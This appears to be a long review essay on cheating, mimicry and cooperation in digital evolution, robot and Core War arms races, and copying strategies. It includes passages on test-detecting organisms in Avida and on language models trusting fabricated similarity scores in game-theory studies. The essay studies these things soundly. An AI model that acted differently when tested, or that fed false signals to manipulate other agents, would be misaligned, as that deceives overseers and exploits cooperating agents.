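The design also excluded two responses that could make mimicry less successful. *Warning Signals Evolve to Disengage Batesian Mimics* (Franks, Ruxton and Sherratt, 2009) models the first, in which harmful prey evolve conspicuous signals that reduce confusion with harmless prey. *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability* describes the second, in which predators may taste prey before deciding whether to eat it when its appearance becomes unreliable. Predators in Avida could not taste prey first, because a successful attack meant eating it, even if it was poisonous.

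False labels were easy to produce in Avida, because a mimic could change its label with a single instruction. *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* (Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen, 2018) predicts that a signal of an individual's quality will be honest if better individuals would benefit from having more of the trait even if it were not a signal. Avida's labels had no use except as signals, so they did not meet this condition.

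### Organisms that stopped replicating under test

Appearances can also matter when an experimenter decides which organisms survive. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) includes a story from Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators. He wanted to study how organisms become robust to harmful mutations while preventing them from evolving to replicate faster. After each mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

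Replication rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and that organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers, so they passed the test and still replicated quickly in the main population.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. This helped, but organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication. One that performed a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it might still perform the task afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates in the main population and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

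This is close to mimicry, since fast organisms survived by resembling slow ones in the test. Mutants survived if they happened to respond to the test's inputs in a way that made them look slow, which didn't require knowing they were in a test. Those that replicated quickly in both environments were eliminated. The final solution worked because it measured replication in the environment where replication affected evolution.

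An anecdote can show that something is possible, but it is poor evidence of how often it happens. Lehman and colleagues used the field's mailing lists to ask for stories, received 90 submissions and published 32. The stories are first-hand and fact-checked, but researchers had no reason to submit experiments in which nothing surprising happened. Ofria's story includes neither the number of runs nor a comparison group.

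Discover magazine (2005) had published an earlier version in which the organisms stopped processing numbers during the test, whereas in the later version they stopped replicating. The two versions agree on the main point, but both come from Ofria, so they do not independently confirm each other. The Z80 soup provides separate support, since programs in a minority of its runs also came to behave differently under test.

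## Altruism and cheating among digital organisms

Avida's mimics survived by resembling prey that predators avoided. Where organisms help one another, an individual can similarly gain by appearing to qualify for help. But it is not obvious why help that lowers the helper's own fitness should evolve.

In biology, altruism is behaviour that lowers an individual's own reproductive success and raises another's, whatever the motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives the example of sterile worker ants and bees, which spend their lives helping the queen to reproduce. A selfish individual, or cheat, in a group of altruists receives as much help as the others but gives none, so it leaves more offspring than they do. Selfishness can spread this way even if every member of the group ends up worse off.

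### Hamilton's rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 how altruism can spread anyway. A gene for helping may reduce the helper's offspring but increase the offspring of others that carry the same gene. If *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* the benefit to the recipient and *r* their relatedness, selection favours helping when

*rb* > *c*.

Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipient is than an average member of the population to carry the gene. It is 1 for clones, one half for full siblings, one eighth for cousins and zero for a random stranger.

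Suppose that a helper gives up 5 units of food, the recipient gains 50, and offspring increase in proportion to food. Helping a cousin, whose relatedness is 1/8, is worth 50 ÷ 8 = 6.25 units to the gene, more than the 5 units the helper gives up. Helping a second cousin, whose relatedness is 1/32, is worth only about 1.6 units, so selection opposes it. Under the rule, selection favors helping at these values only when relatedness is above 5/50, or 0.1.

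Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, tested the rule on simulated robots that pushed food items to a wall. A robot could keep the reward for an item or share it among the seven others in its group. The researchers set relatedness by choosing how many group members were clones, and set costs and benefits through the rewards. They evolved 20 populations for 500 generations under each combination of five levels of relatedness and five cost-to-benefit ratios. Sharing became common whenever relatedness exceeded the cost-to-benefit ratio and rare whenever it was lower. Where the two were equal, the robots shared about half their items on average, as they had at the start.

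Hamilton's rule can hold even when genes interact in ways that his original derivation did not allow for, as the robots' genes did. But the experimenters fixed the costs and benefits, which are hard to measure in nature.

Biologists still disagree about how to calculate inclusive fitness. Some recent papers propose crediting individuals with the help they receive as well as the help they give. Wild and West (2026) reply in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* that this can count the same offspring twice, and they defend Hamilton's version.

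### Choosing whom to help in Avida

A gene for helping does better the more accurately it directs help to its own copies. Ideally, it would give its carriers a visible marker, such as a green beard, and make them help only others with that marker. Biologists proposed such "green beard" genes as a thought experiment and later found a few real ones.

*Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting* (Clune, Goldsby and colleagues, 2010) describes experiments in Avida in which several ways of directing help competed. Organisms with 100 instructions each lived on a grid of 3,600 cells and reproduced sexually. None could donate energy at the start, but they could evolve instructions that donated it to one of their eight neighbours. Each donation took 5 units from the donor and gave the recipient 50, and an organism could make at most 100 donations. Each experiment had 50 runs.

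| Who could receive a donation | Result |
|---|---|
| Any neighbour | Selected against |
| A parent or offspring | Close to 100 donations per organism, if the only alternative was donating at random |
| A neighbour with at least about 85% the same code | About 90 donations per organism, against fewer than 10 to kin |
| A neighbour that had made at least one green-beard donation | Lost to donation by similarity |
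| A neighbour that had made at least 100 green-beard donations | Beat donation by kinship and by similarity |
| A neighbour that had made exactly as many such donations as the donor | Beat donation by kinship and by similarity |

Donating by similarity outperformed donating to kin because similarity better predicted which organisms carried the gene. Sexual reproduction mixes two genomes, so a parent and its offspring can differ substantially. On average, donors and recipients differed by about 14 mutations when organisms donated to kin, and by between 7 and 8 when they donated by similarity.

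These results held only when the benefit was at least about three times the cost. Hamilton's rule requires only a factor of two for parents and offspring, whose relatedness is one half. Competition between neighbours for the same cells may explain some of the difference.

### When the minimum is enough

The green beard should have won from the beginning, since it directed help only to other helpers. It failed because a single donation was enough to qualify for help. In a population where everyone makes two donations, an organism that makes only one saves 5 units and still qualifies for everyone else's help. Its descendants spread, and donations fall to the minimum.

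Clune and colleagues tested this explanation by setting the minimum at 1, 25, 50 and 100 donations. In each case, the average rose to the required number and hardly exceeded it. These cheats, which the researchers call a kind of "falsebeard", qualify as helpers without forging anything, by making only about as many donations as the definition requires.

Donation by kinship or similarity had no minimum, yet it rose almost to the limit. The researchers explain this with a thought experiment in which a mutant that gives less can exploit only the close relatives that still recognise it. Once its descendants have replaced those relatives, they can depend only on one another, and more generous families displace them. The researchers did not trace such families through their runs.

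The last rule in the table works like a beard whose colour shows exactly how generous its owner is, so an organism that gives less changes colour and loses its old partners. Cooperation under this rule did not depend on family ties, since donors and recipients were 53 mutations apart on average. It also evolved when offspring landed at random on the grid.

However, organisms could not fake the colour of the ordinary green beard, because the system ran each newborn in a test environment and set its colour to the number of donations it made. Clune and colleagues contrast this with an earlier model by Jansen and van Baalen, in which organisms inherited colour and generosity separately. Cheats with the right colour kept appearing in that model and replaced each group of altruists in turn. Clune and colleagues think a gene that ties the two traits together is unlikely to arise in nature. Such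 a link would be easier to arrange among AI agents, because a platform could record what each agent contributes, but it would work only if the agents could not alter the record.

### Spatial structure and cooperation between species

Biologists commonly expect spatial structure to favour cooperation, because when offspring stay near their parents, helpers are likely to have other helpers as neighbours. Boots, Childs and colleagues report support for this from a laboratory population of insects (*Experimental evidence that local interactions select against selfish behaviour*). In the dissertation *Suicide, Signals, and Symbionts* (2017), Vostinar found the same in simulated bacteria that release a substance useful to all. Cooperators completely displaced cheats on a grid but could not reliably outcompete them in a well-mixed population.

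Living near relatives is not always enough for altruism to evolve, even within one species. Avida's organisms left their offspring nearby, but donating to random neighbours was still selected against.

The dissertation also studied partnerships between different species. In its simulation, Symbulation, each host can carry one symbiont, an organism that lives with the host and may help or harm it. Each individual inherits a number from −1 (fully antagonistic) to 1 (fully cooperative). For example, a host with the value −0.3 and 20 units of resources spends 6 on defence. A symbiont with the value −0.8 overcomes that defence and steals half of the remaining 14. If both values are positive, the host gives the symbiont a share of its resources and the symbiont returns part of the proceeds.

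A symbiont can reach new hosts by infecting them or by passing directly to its own host's offspring (vertical transmission). Symbionts became parasites when vertical transmission never happened, but both sides cooperated fully when it always happened, because a symbiont could then reproduce only if its host did.

Vostinar then compared populations whose offspring could land anywhere with populations whose offspring stayed in neighbouring cells.

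| Chance of vertical transmission | Average behaviour, offspring anywhere | Average behaviour, offspring nearby |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.99 | −0.69 |
| 60% | 0.66 | −0.22 |
| 70% | 0.76 | 0.39 |

Spatial structure made the partners somewhat less antagonistic at 30 per cent, but at 60 per cent it turned cooperation into mild antagonism. In *The Thin Line Between Parasites and Mutualists*, an article for Towards Data Science, Vostinar recalls that the team was sure there was a bug and accepted the result only after much testing and another laboratory's mathematical model had predicted it.

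The probable cause is a shortage of partners to choose from. A host in Symbulation can't expel a bad symbiont, but a host with a bad symbiont reproduces slowly, so a neighbour's offspring is likely to replace it. This replacement improves matters only if some neighbours have better symbionts. At 60 per cent, symbionts in the same neighbourhood were less varied when offspring stayed close, while at 30 per cent there was no significant difference. *Spatial Structure Can Decrease Symbiotic Cooperation* (Vostinar and Ofria, 2019), the published version of the work, gives the same explanation. The explanation rests on a correlation, since the dissertation measured the variety of symbionts but did not change it independently. *Spatial structure and interspecific cooperation*, a separate theoretical study by Verbruggen, El Mouden and colleagues, also found that spatial structure can work against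 cooperation by limiting the choice of partners.

The grid that kept some Stringmol populations alive is therefore not a general remedy for exploitation. Keeping AI agents in small fixed groups might protect cooperators from cheats outside the group, but it could also leave an agent with no alternative to a bad partner.

### Similarity signals among language models

Language models may also treat similarity as a reason to cooperate. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, August 2026) tested nine models, mostly with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each receives 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 3 and the cooperator nothing. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, yet both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

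The researchers told each model that the other agent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to its own, from 0 to 100, and collected ten answers at each level. When the instructions did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a similarity of 80 per cent, then went back to defecting at higher levels. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout.

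Many of the models' written explanations contained the same calculation. If the partner makes the same choice with probability *s* and otherwise defects, cooperating earns 2*s* on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when *s* is above one half. This condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with similarity in place of relatedness. It can be written *sb* > *c*, where *b* is the 2 points the partner gains and *c* is the 1 point the player gives up. Raising the benefit to 5 and then 10 points lowered the predicted threshold to 20 and 10 per cent. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost always once similarity reached somewhere between 10 and 30 per cent.

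A gene for helping spreads because its copies benefit, even if the helper loses, whereas a model that cooperates here expects to gain, because it treats its own choice as evidence of what a similar partner will choose. The models' explanations rarely expressed concern for the partners' combined score, so this is not altruism in the biological sense. Treating one's own choice as evidence is disputed, because choosing to cooperate does not cause the partner to cooperate. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the partner's choice as independent of its own and defected for that reason.

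Results in the other four games were mixed:

- In a public goods game with three players, where contributions grow and everyone shares them equally, only Gemini cooperated at high rates, from 60 per cent similarity upwards. DeepSeek and Gemma never exceeded 42 per cent cooperation, and Claude stopped cooperating.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, where two sellers gain by undercutting each other's prices, Gemini responded much as before. Gemma kept its price high only at 100 per cent similarity, and then only about 60 per cent of the time.
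- In the Stag Hunt, where cooperation is already the best reply to a cooperator, the main effect was that low similarity discouraged it.
- In Chicken, where two drivers head for each other and a crash is the worst outcome, the models mostly gave way even without a signal, and nearly any similarity score made them do so more often.

Wording also affected whether the models cooperated. When Kundu and colleagues described the same score as a difference, Gemma cooperated only at a difference of zero, and Claude always defected. They chose models partly for their low cost, so the strongest models may behave differently.

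### False similarity as a form of cheating

The study's most worrying result is that the source of the score hardly mattered. The researchers told the models that the score came from one of ten tests, on subjects such as moral choices, personality or expert knowledge. Two of the ten were coin tosses and die rolls, which reveal nothing about a partner. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised these scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 per cent.

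An agent that presents a false score of 90 per cent and then defects would receive 3 points from a trusting partner, while the partner would receive none. Like Avida's falsebeards, it would receive cooperation without returning it, and its false score would also make it a mimic. Kundu and colleagues warn that fabricated signals could be used to manipulate deployed agents, but they did not test whether agents with false scores could spread through a population.

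The game's payoffs determine how many fakes cooperation could withstand. Suppose that genuine partners with a score of 80 per cent match a model's choice 80 per cent of the time and otherwise defect, while fakes always defect. If *f* is the share of fakes, cooperating earns an average of 2 × 0.8 × (1 − *f*) points, while defecting earns 1. Cooperating therefore earns less than defecting once fakes make up more than 37.5 per cent of partners with that score. If the benefit is 10 points instead of 2, the limit rises to 87.5 per cent. Cooperation can withstand more fakes when the stakes are higher, as with strong poison in Avida.

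A similarity score can also mislead when nobody has forged it. When the researchers measured how often five of the models gave the same answers, similarity was at least 62 per cent on three of the four tests. One of the five, GPT-5.4 mini, defected whatever the score, so a partner that trusted its high score would have lost points. On the fourth test, a set of very hard factual questions, the models' answers agreed much less, and the models almost always defected. But when the models judged similarity themselves from each other's answers and reasoning, they rated it high on this test too, and cooperation returned.

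In Avida, an organism whose code resembled an altruist's was likely to be an altruist too, because organisms inherited altruism along with the rest of their code. Two language models, however, can agree on moral questions and still disagree about whether similarity is a reason to cooperate.

### Conditions shared by several systems

Cooperation lasted in these systems when its benefits went mainly to other cooperators. This happened through relatedness among the robots, and through similar code or a matching record of donations in Avida. Vertical transmission had much the same effect in Symbulation, even though host and symbiont shared no genes, because it made the symbiont's reproduction depend on the host's. Tierra's social programs had no such safeguard, so a cheater could settle between them.

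The benefit to the recipient also had to be large enough relative to what the donor gave up, as the experiments with robots, Avida and language models all show. Any marker or score that partners relied on had to reflect how the other party would behave, and both Avida's pass mark of one donation and the random scores given to language models failed to do this. Spatial structure is not on this list because its effect depended on the species involved and how symbionts spread.

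Conditions that preserve cooperation may not be enough to start it. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* describes simulated robots that never evolved reciprocal helping on their own. When the researchers added about one reciprocating robot per generation, reciprocal helping persisted in all 15 runs. In Symbulation, strong cooperation likewise did not evolve from neutral partners on a grid, even at rates of vertical transmission that could maintain it. Developers can train AI agents to cooperate before deploying them, so the harder problem is probably keeping cooperation stable once the agents begin to copy whatever earns the most.

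## Sorting networks and Core War: arms races run to produce better programs

Parasites pushed Avida's hosts towards difficult tasks, and engineers have used the same kind of pressure to get programs that people want. They evolve solutions to a problem alongside opponents that score points by defeating those solutions. The engineer defines fitness by deciding what counts as a win, so these races provide little evidence on how exploitation begins. They are more useful for judging whether an arms race leads to lasting improvement.

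### Hillis's sorting networks

According to a doctoral thesis by Cartlidge (2004), researchers who used evolution to solve problems largely overlooked coevolution until the computer scientist Daniel Hillis applied it to sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons that puts numbers in order. Each comparison swaps the numbers in two positions if they are in the wrong order. Three numbers need three comparisons: positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. These turn 3, 2, 1 into 2, 3, 1, then 2, 1, 3, then 1, 2, 3.

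Shorter networks make sorting programs faster and circuits simpler. For 16 numbers, the best known network had 65 comparisons in 1962 and 63 in 1964. Many experts thought 63 was the minimum, but in 1969 other researchers found networks with 62 and then 60.

In *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure*, Hillis (1990) placed 65,536 sorting networks on a grid. Each had 60 to 120 comparisons, and all began with the same 32, which Hillis took from the best human designs. A network's score was the share of test inputs it sorted correctly. In each generation, the worse half died and the survivors mated with networks nearby. In runs of up to 5,000 generations, the best network had 65 comparisons.

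Hillis saw two reasons for the slow progress. Populations settled on designs that could not improve without first getting worse, and the tests became too easy. After a few generations, almost every working network passed most of the tests, so the scores hardly distinguished better networks from worse ones.

Hillis therefore let the tests evolve too, in a second population. Each member was a set of 10 to 20 test inputs and scored a point for every input that the network at its grid position failed to sort. Hillis called these sets parasites but noted that "predators" would also fit. "Predators" fits better, since the tests do not use the networks' machinery to copy themselves.

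The best network evolved with evolving tests had 61 comparisons, compared with 65 without them and 60 for the best human design. If many networks shared a flaw, tests that exposed it spread, so a flawed design could not stay common for long. Runs with fixed scoring tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, but runs with evolving tests showed no sign of this after tens of thousands.

Hillis gives the best networks from the comparison but not the number of runs. Evolving the tests also reduced the computation needed for each generation, because a few hard tests were enough, so some of the improvement may have come from running for longer. Hillis also tried tests that varied over time or across the grid without evolving, but does not give their results, so it is unclear how much of the gain required an opponent that responds rather than just varied tests.

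### Cycling, disengagement and over-specialisation

Later researchers found that such races often fail to produce lasting improvement, partly because strategies can cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If everyone uses B, A spreads. C then replaces A, B replaces C, and the population is back where it started, although each new strategy beat the one before it. Watson and Pollack described coevolution in a deliberately minimal system in 2001, and *Digital Red Queen* cites their work for this kind of cycling. Researchers have also seen it in Core War.

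In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, Nolfi and Floreano (1998) observed a four-step cycle in simulations of small wheeled robots. The predator had a camera, and the prey could move twice as fast.

1. Prey waited beside a wall, and predators that chased them did well.
2. Prey evolved to keep moving fast, which let them outrun the chasers.
3. Predators evolved to stay in one area and attack when prey came close.
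4. Prey went back to waiting beside a wall, where these predators did not come for them, and chasing became worthwhile again.

In one run, fast-moving prey appeared at generation 21, another strategy replaced them 15 generations later, and they reappeared at generations 58 and 98. On average over ten runs, neither side was better overall after 100 generations.

Nolfi and Floreano argue that cycling is not always a failure. If no strategy beats all the others, a population does best by using whichever one beats its current opponents and being ready to switch. Avida's hosts, which evolved to swap tasks with a single mutation, are an example. Cycling also depended on the robots' abilities. When the prey also had a camera, they could improve their escapes instead of changing strategy, and both sides got better for many generations.

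In disengagement, one side wins so completely that selection on the other stops. If every sorting network failed all its tests, all would score zero and the system would have no basis for choosing which half to remove. Nolfi and Floreano produced the same problem by evolving new predators against a single, unchanging champion prey. In eight of ten runs, even the best new predators caught it less than 15 per cent of the time. The early predators almost never caught it, so selection could not favour the more promising ones. Predators that had evolved alongside the prey did better because they had started with prey that were easier to catch.

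*Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) proposes making the parasites less virulent. For instance, an engineer could give a set of tests its highest score for defeating three-quarters of the networks instead of all of them, so that the tests still separate better networks from worse ones. The paper's results suggest that this helps when evolving sorting networks. The remedy requires somebody to set the scores, because a parasite whose fitness is emergent gains nothing from sparing hosts just to keep the arms race going.

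Over-specialisation means adapting to the current opponent at the expense of performance against others. In the first experiment in *Digital Red Queen*, a language model repeatedly revised Core War programs to beat one human-written program, and did this separately for each of 294 human-written programs. Between them, the resulting specialists defeated or tied with 96 per cent of the human programs, but each specialist defeated or tied with only 28 per cent on average.

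### Measuring progress

A win rate against current rivals doesn't show whether an arms race is producing better programs. If both sides improve equally, the rate stays the same. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay in the same place. If the two sides cycle through the same strategies, each change of strategy brings easy wins, but neither side improves overall.

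In 1995, Cliff and Miller proposed testing the best individual of each generation against the best opponents of all earlier generations. In a genuine arms race, newer individuals should beat the opponents their ancestors faced. Nolfi and Floreano added opponents from later generations and called the test a master tournament. It requires many contests, since a run of 500 generations has 250,000 possible pairings between the two sides' champions. Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, cut this to 2,500 by sampling about every tenth generation, which is enough to show long-term trends.

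These tests use opponents from only one run, and Miconi and Channon point out that an individual may beat all of them without being good in general. So they also tested individuals against opponents from other runs. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of progress on this basis.

| Kind of progress | Opponents in the test | Why the result may mislead |
|---|---|---|
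| Local | Current or recent rivals | Cycling can look like improvement, and equal improvement can look like no change |
| Historical | Rivals from earlier in the same run | Success may depend on the particular rivals that evolved in that run |
| Global | In principle all possible rivals; in practice, rivals from independent runs | The sample may leave out important strategies |

### A language model against its own earlier programs

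*Digital Red Queen*, by researchers at MIT and the company Sakana AI, measured progress against programs that people had written. Each run starts with one Core War program. In the first round, a language model evolves a program to defeat it. In each later round, the model evolves a new program to defeat all the previous winners, which stay unchanged, in a single battle.

Within a round, the system keeps a collection of programs, grouped into types by how many threads they start and how much memory they use. It picks one at random and asks the model to modify it to improve its performance. The new version then fights the earlier winners in 20 battles with random starting positions. It enters the collection if it does better than the existing program of its type, or if the collection has no program of that type. Comparing only programs of the same type preserves variety. When the researchers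 treated all programs as one type, performance fell, especially in later rounds.

Programs earn points by surviving, and earn more by eliminating others. The system divides each battle's points equally among its time steps, and the programs still alive at each step share that step's points. If two programs compete for two points and one eliminates the other halfway through, the survivor earns half a point for the first half and a full point for the second, for a total of 1.5.

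The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025 that contained little knowledge of Core War. Larger models did not do much better in early trials. A program that GPT-4.1 mini wrote without any evolution beat 1.7 per cent of the human-written programs on average, and eight attempts together beat 22 per cent. The specialists from the first experiment, each evolved for 1,000 steps, together beat 89 per cent outright.

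In the main experiment, the researchers did 96 independent runs, each starting from a different human-written program. They varied how many past winners a new program had to face, from only the latest to the last ten, and they treat the version with ten as the full method. They then tested the winners one-on-one against 317 human-written programs and defined a winner's generality as the share it beat or tied.

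Average generality rose over the rounds, regardless of how many past winners the new programs faced. One program that the researchers chose as an example defeated 80 per cent of the human-written programs and tied with another 4 per cent. This is good evidence of global progress, because the evolving programs did not train against the human-written ones. But the human-written programs came from two public collections, so beating most of them does not show that an evolved program could beat the strongest.

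Programs from different runs also came to behave more alike. The researchers measured each program's behaviour by its score against each human-written program, and these scores varied less between runs as the rounds went on. The source code did not become more alike by their measure, so the runs seem to have found different ways of doing similar things. *Digital Red Queen* compares this to convergent evolution, in which separate species evolve similar traits, such as the eyes of insects and mammals.

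The convergence was weak and did not occur in every run, and the trend implies that complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. The rise in generality may explain some of it, since programs that beat nearly every opponent necessarily have similar scores. All the runs also used the same language model and similar instructions, so the model's tendencies may have contributed. Repeating the experiment with several models would help separate these explanations.

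To measure cycling, the researchers counted sets of three winners in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. They found 77 per cent fewer such sets when new programs faced the last ten winners than when they faced only the latest one.

### How much past opponents contribute

Engineers call a store of past winners a hall of fame, a term from Rosin and Belew's work in the 1990s. They gave two reasons to save old individuals: as material for new ones and as opponents to test them against. *Digital Red Queen* does both, but its main experiment varied only the number of opponents. Even when new programs faced only the latest winner, each round's search started with all the earlier winners in its collection. A useful technique from an early round was therefore still available later, which may help explain why generality rose in every version. The results show that facing more past opponents reduces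 cycling, but not how much progress would remain if the system kept no earlier programs.

Keeping past opponents also makes the newest one less important. In the tenth round, the latest winner is one of ten opponents, so the challenge changes less than it did in the second. *Digital Red Queen* acknowledges that this partly explains why behaviour within a run changed more slowly over time. The old winners are fixed, so the process differs from coevolution between two populations that keep responding to each other.

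Nolfi and Floreano tested a hall of fame with their robots, drawing opponents at random from all previous generations instead of only the last ten. With the original robots, both sides improved steadily against past opponents and tended to be better overall than robots evolved without the hall of fame. When the prey had a camera, the hall of fame again produced steady progress against past opponents, but robots evolved without it tended to win direct contests. The results varied a lot between runs, but they show that steady progress against past opponents does not guarantee stronger individuals.

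*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* compares a simple archive of past winners with three other methods, again using simulated predators and prey. Each method had ten runs and the same total simulated experience. The researchers then tested the best predators and prey from each method against champions from all four. In the table, higher scores mean faster captures for predators and longer survival for prey.

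| Method | Opponents during evolution | Predators' score | Prey's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | Winners from all past generations | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Maxsolve* | A limited archive that drops weaker past winners | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive* | A shared archive from ten separate lineages | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | Selected members of a current population of 80, with no archive | 0.572 | 0.720 |

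All four methods made global progress in the long run, but only Generalist improved in every phase. The others sometimes got worse despite their archives. Generalist trains each candidate against ten opponents, then tests it against all 80 and keeps it only if it outperforms an existing member of the population. This removes changes that help only against the opponents used in training. The simple archive did significantly worse than the archive drawn from ten lineages, which suggests that the variety of opponents matters more than a complete record of one lineage.

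No natural population can preserve all its past opponents, and natural parasites may lose the ability to infect earlier hosts. National Geographic's *Mud time capsules show evolutionary arms race between host and parasite* describes bacteria that infect water fleas. Pond sediment preserved the history of both. As the bacteria adapted to the fleas' changing defences, they lost some of their ability to infect earlier generations. Over time they became no better at infecting fleas, but their infections became more harmful, which infection rates alone would not have shown.

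Populations can keep a partial record of past opponents without an archive, as Avida's parasites did by retaining tasks that matched earlier hosts. Developers who test each new AI agent against every known attack are deliberately keeping a hall of fame. Agents that adapt only to their current rivals lack this protection, so they are more likely to lose old defences and be vulnerable when an old attack returns.

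## Free-riding among agents that learn by copying one another

Digital organisms inherit their code and mostly keep it for life, whereas animals, people and AI agents can also copy behaviour from one another. This allows a kind of free-riding in which a copier benefits from what others worked to find out, without needing access to their code.

### Rogers's paradox

In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988), the anthropologist Alan Rogers imagined a species called the snerdwump. Its environment has two states, each with one right behaviour. In every generation, a disturbance occurs with probability *u*, after which the two states are equally likely. A snerdwump has a baseline fitness *w*, and it gains *b* if its behaviour is right or loses *b* if it is wrong.

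Some snerdwumps are learners. They investigate the environment and always find the right behaviour, which costs them a fraction *c* of the benefit. Their fitness is the same whatever the others do:

*w* + *b*(1 − *c*)

The rest are copiers, which adopt the behaviour of a random member of the previous generation. In the simplest case, copying carries no penalty. The copied behaviour goes back to some learner, perhaps through a chain of other copiers. If no disturbance has occurred since that learner acquired it, the behaviour is still right. Otherwise it is right half the time, and gains and losses cancel out on average.

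Let *p* be the share of copiers. The chance that a copied behaviour is *t* generations old is *p*ᵗ⁻¹(1 − *p*), and the chance of no disturbance in that time is (1 − *u*)ᵗ. Adding up all possible ages gives a copier's fitness:

*w* + *b*(1 − *p*)(1 − *u*) / (1 − *p*(1 − *u*))

The table shows the results when *w* and *b* are 1, learning costs 0.4 and the chance of a disturbance is 0.1.

| Share of copiers | Learner's fitness | Copier's fitness | Population average |
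|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.60 | 1.90 | 1.60 |
| 50% | 1.60 | 1.82 | 1.71 |
| 83% | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 95% | 1.60 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

Copiers spread as long as they do better than learners, so the population settles at about 83 per cent copiers. Its average fitness is then 1.60, the same as if nobody copied. This result is known as Rogers's paradox. A moderate amount of copying does raise average fitness, but copiers still do better than learners at that level, so they keep spreading until the gain is gone.

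A more stable environment does not raise the average in the long run. If the chance of a disturbance falls to 0.01, the share of copiers rises to 98.5 per cent and the average stays at 1.60.

### Parasites on information

Researchers at first saw social learning as informationally "parasitic", according to *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West*. The comparison fits 45aaa, Tierra's first parasite, quite well, because it used its hosts' code without taking their processor time. A copier in Rogers's model takes even less, because a learner's fitness does not depend on how many others copy it. The harm falls on other copiers, because the information in circulation gets older as copiers replace learners.

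Copiers are closer to cheaters than to parasites, because they exploit a shared benefit, up-to-date information. Economists treat this as a free-rider problem. As *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* explains, if explorers cannot keep their findings to themselves, rational agents explore less than would be best for the group. Experiments with people have given mixed results. Several research groups have found that people copy less than is optimal in the models, but AI agents may not share that reluctance.

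A population with copiers can also end up worse off than one made up only of learners. In *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009) simulated 6,400 individuals on a grid. When individuals copied only their neighbours and left offspring nearby, copiers could take over almost completely, especially if learning greatly reduced fitness. Copiers at the edge of their territory had learners as neighbours and did very well, so the territory grew, while copiers in the interior did badly. A learner that appeared in the interior could not spread, because its neighbours immediately copied it without losing fitness to learning. When survival depended on fitness, some populations died out. Spatial structure made free-riding more damaging in this model, although it protected some replicators in Stringmol.

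### Checking before use

Rogers listed several simplifications in his model that might explain why human culture is useful. Snerdwumps do not prefer to copy successful individuals or better behaviours, never improve what they copy, and do not choose between learning and copying based on the quality of the information. *When does selection favor learning from the old?* found that adding age groups to the model does not remove the paradox. Copying raises average fitness only if it makes individual learning easier or more accurate.

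Critical social learning, which Enquist and colleagues proposed in 2007, is a strategy that does this. A critical learner copies first and investigates only if the copied behaviour turns out to be wrong. If everyone in the example above does this and checking doesn't reduce fitness, everyone ends up with the right behaviour. Copying then fails only when the environment has switched, which happens in 5 per cent of generations. Average fitness is therefore 2 − 0.05 × 0.4 = 1.98, compared with 1.60 for learners alone.

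However, a copier that never checked would have a fitness of 1.90 in this population, so plain copiers can invade and free-ride on other agents' checks if a check reduces fitness by more than 0.08. Stringmol's replicators lost some of their defences in a similar way.

In Rendell and colleagues' grid model, critical learning removed the paradox under many conditions, and so did the reverse strategy of investigating first and copying only if that fails. The reverse strategy did better where the right behaviour differed from place to place, because copied behaviour was often unsuitable there. Critical learners then had to investigate as well as copy, and the effort of both counted against them. Under some conditions, plain copying still beat both strategies.

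These results assume that an individual can recognise a wrong behaviour without knowing the right one. An AI agent can often do this with copied code by running tests. Recognising bad advice is much harder when the harm appears weeks later.

### A tournament of learning strategies

*Why Copy Others?* (Rendell, Boyd and colleagues, 2010) describes a tournament with a prize of €10,000 for the best learning strategy, which drew 104 entries. Agents could learn 100 behaviours, a few of which paid far more than the rest, and the payoffs changed at random over time. In each round, an agent made one of three moves:

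- Innovate, which revealed the exact payoff of a random behaviour it did not know.
- Observe, which showed it a behaviour that another agent was using, with possible errors in both the behaviour and the payoff.
- Exploit, which used a known behaviour and collected the payoff.

Every move took one round, so copying was no faster than innovating. Agents with higher average payoffs left more offspring, which usually inherited their strategy.

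The winning entry, discountmachine, learned almost entirely by observing, although the organisers had not expected heavy copying to win. But 53 per cent of all Observe moves in the first stage taught the observing agent nothing new, mostly because it already knew the behaviour.

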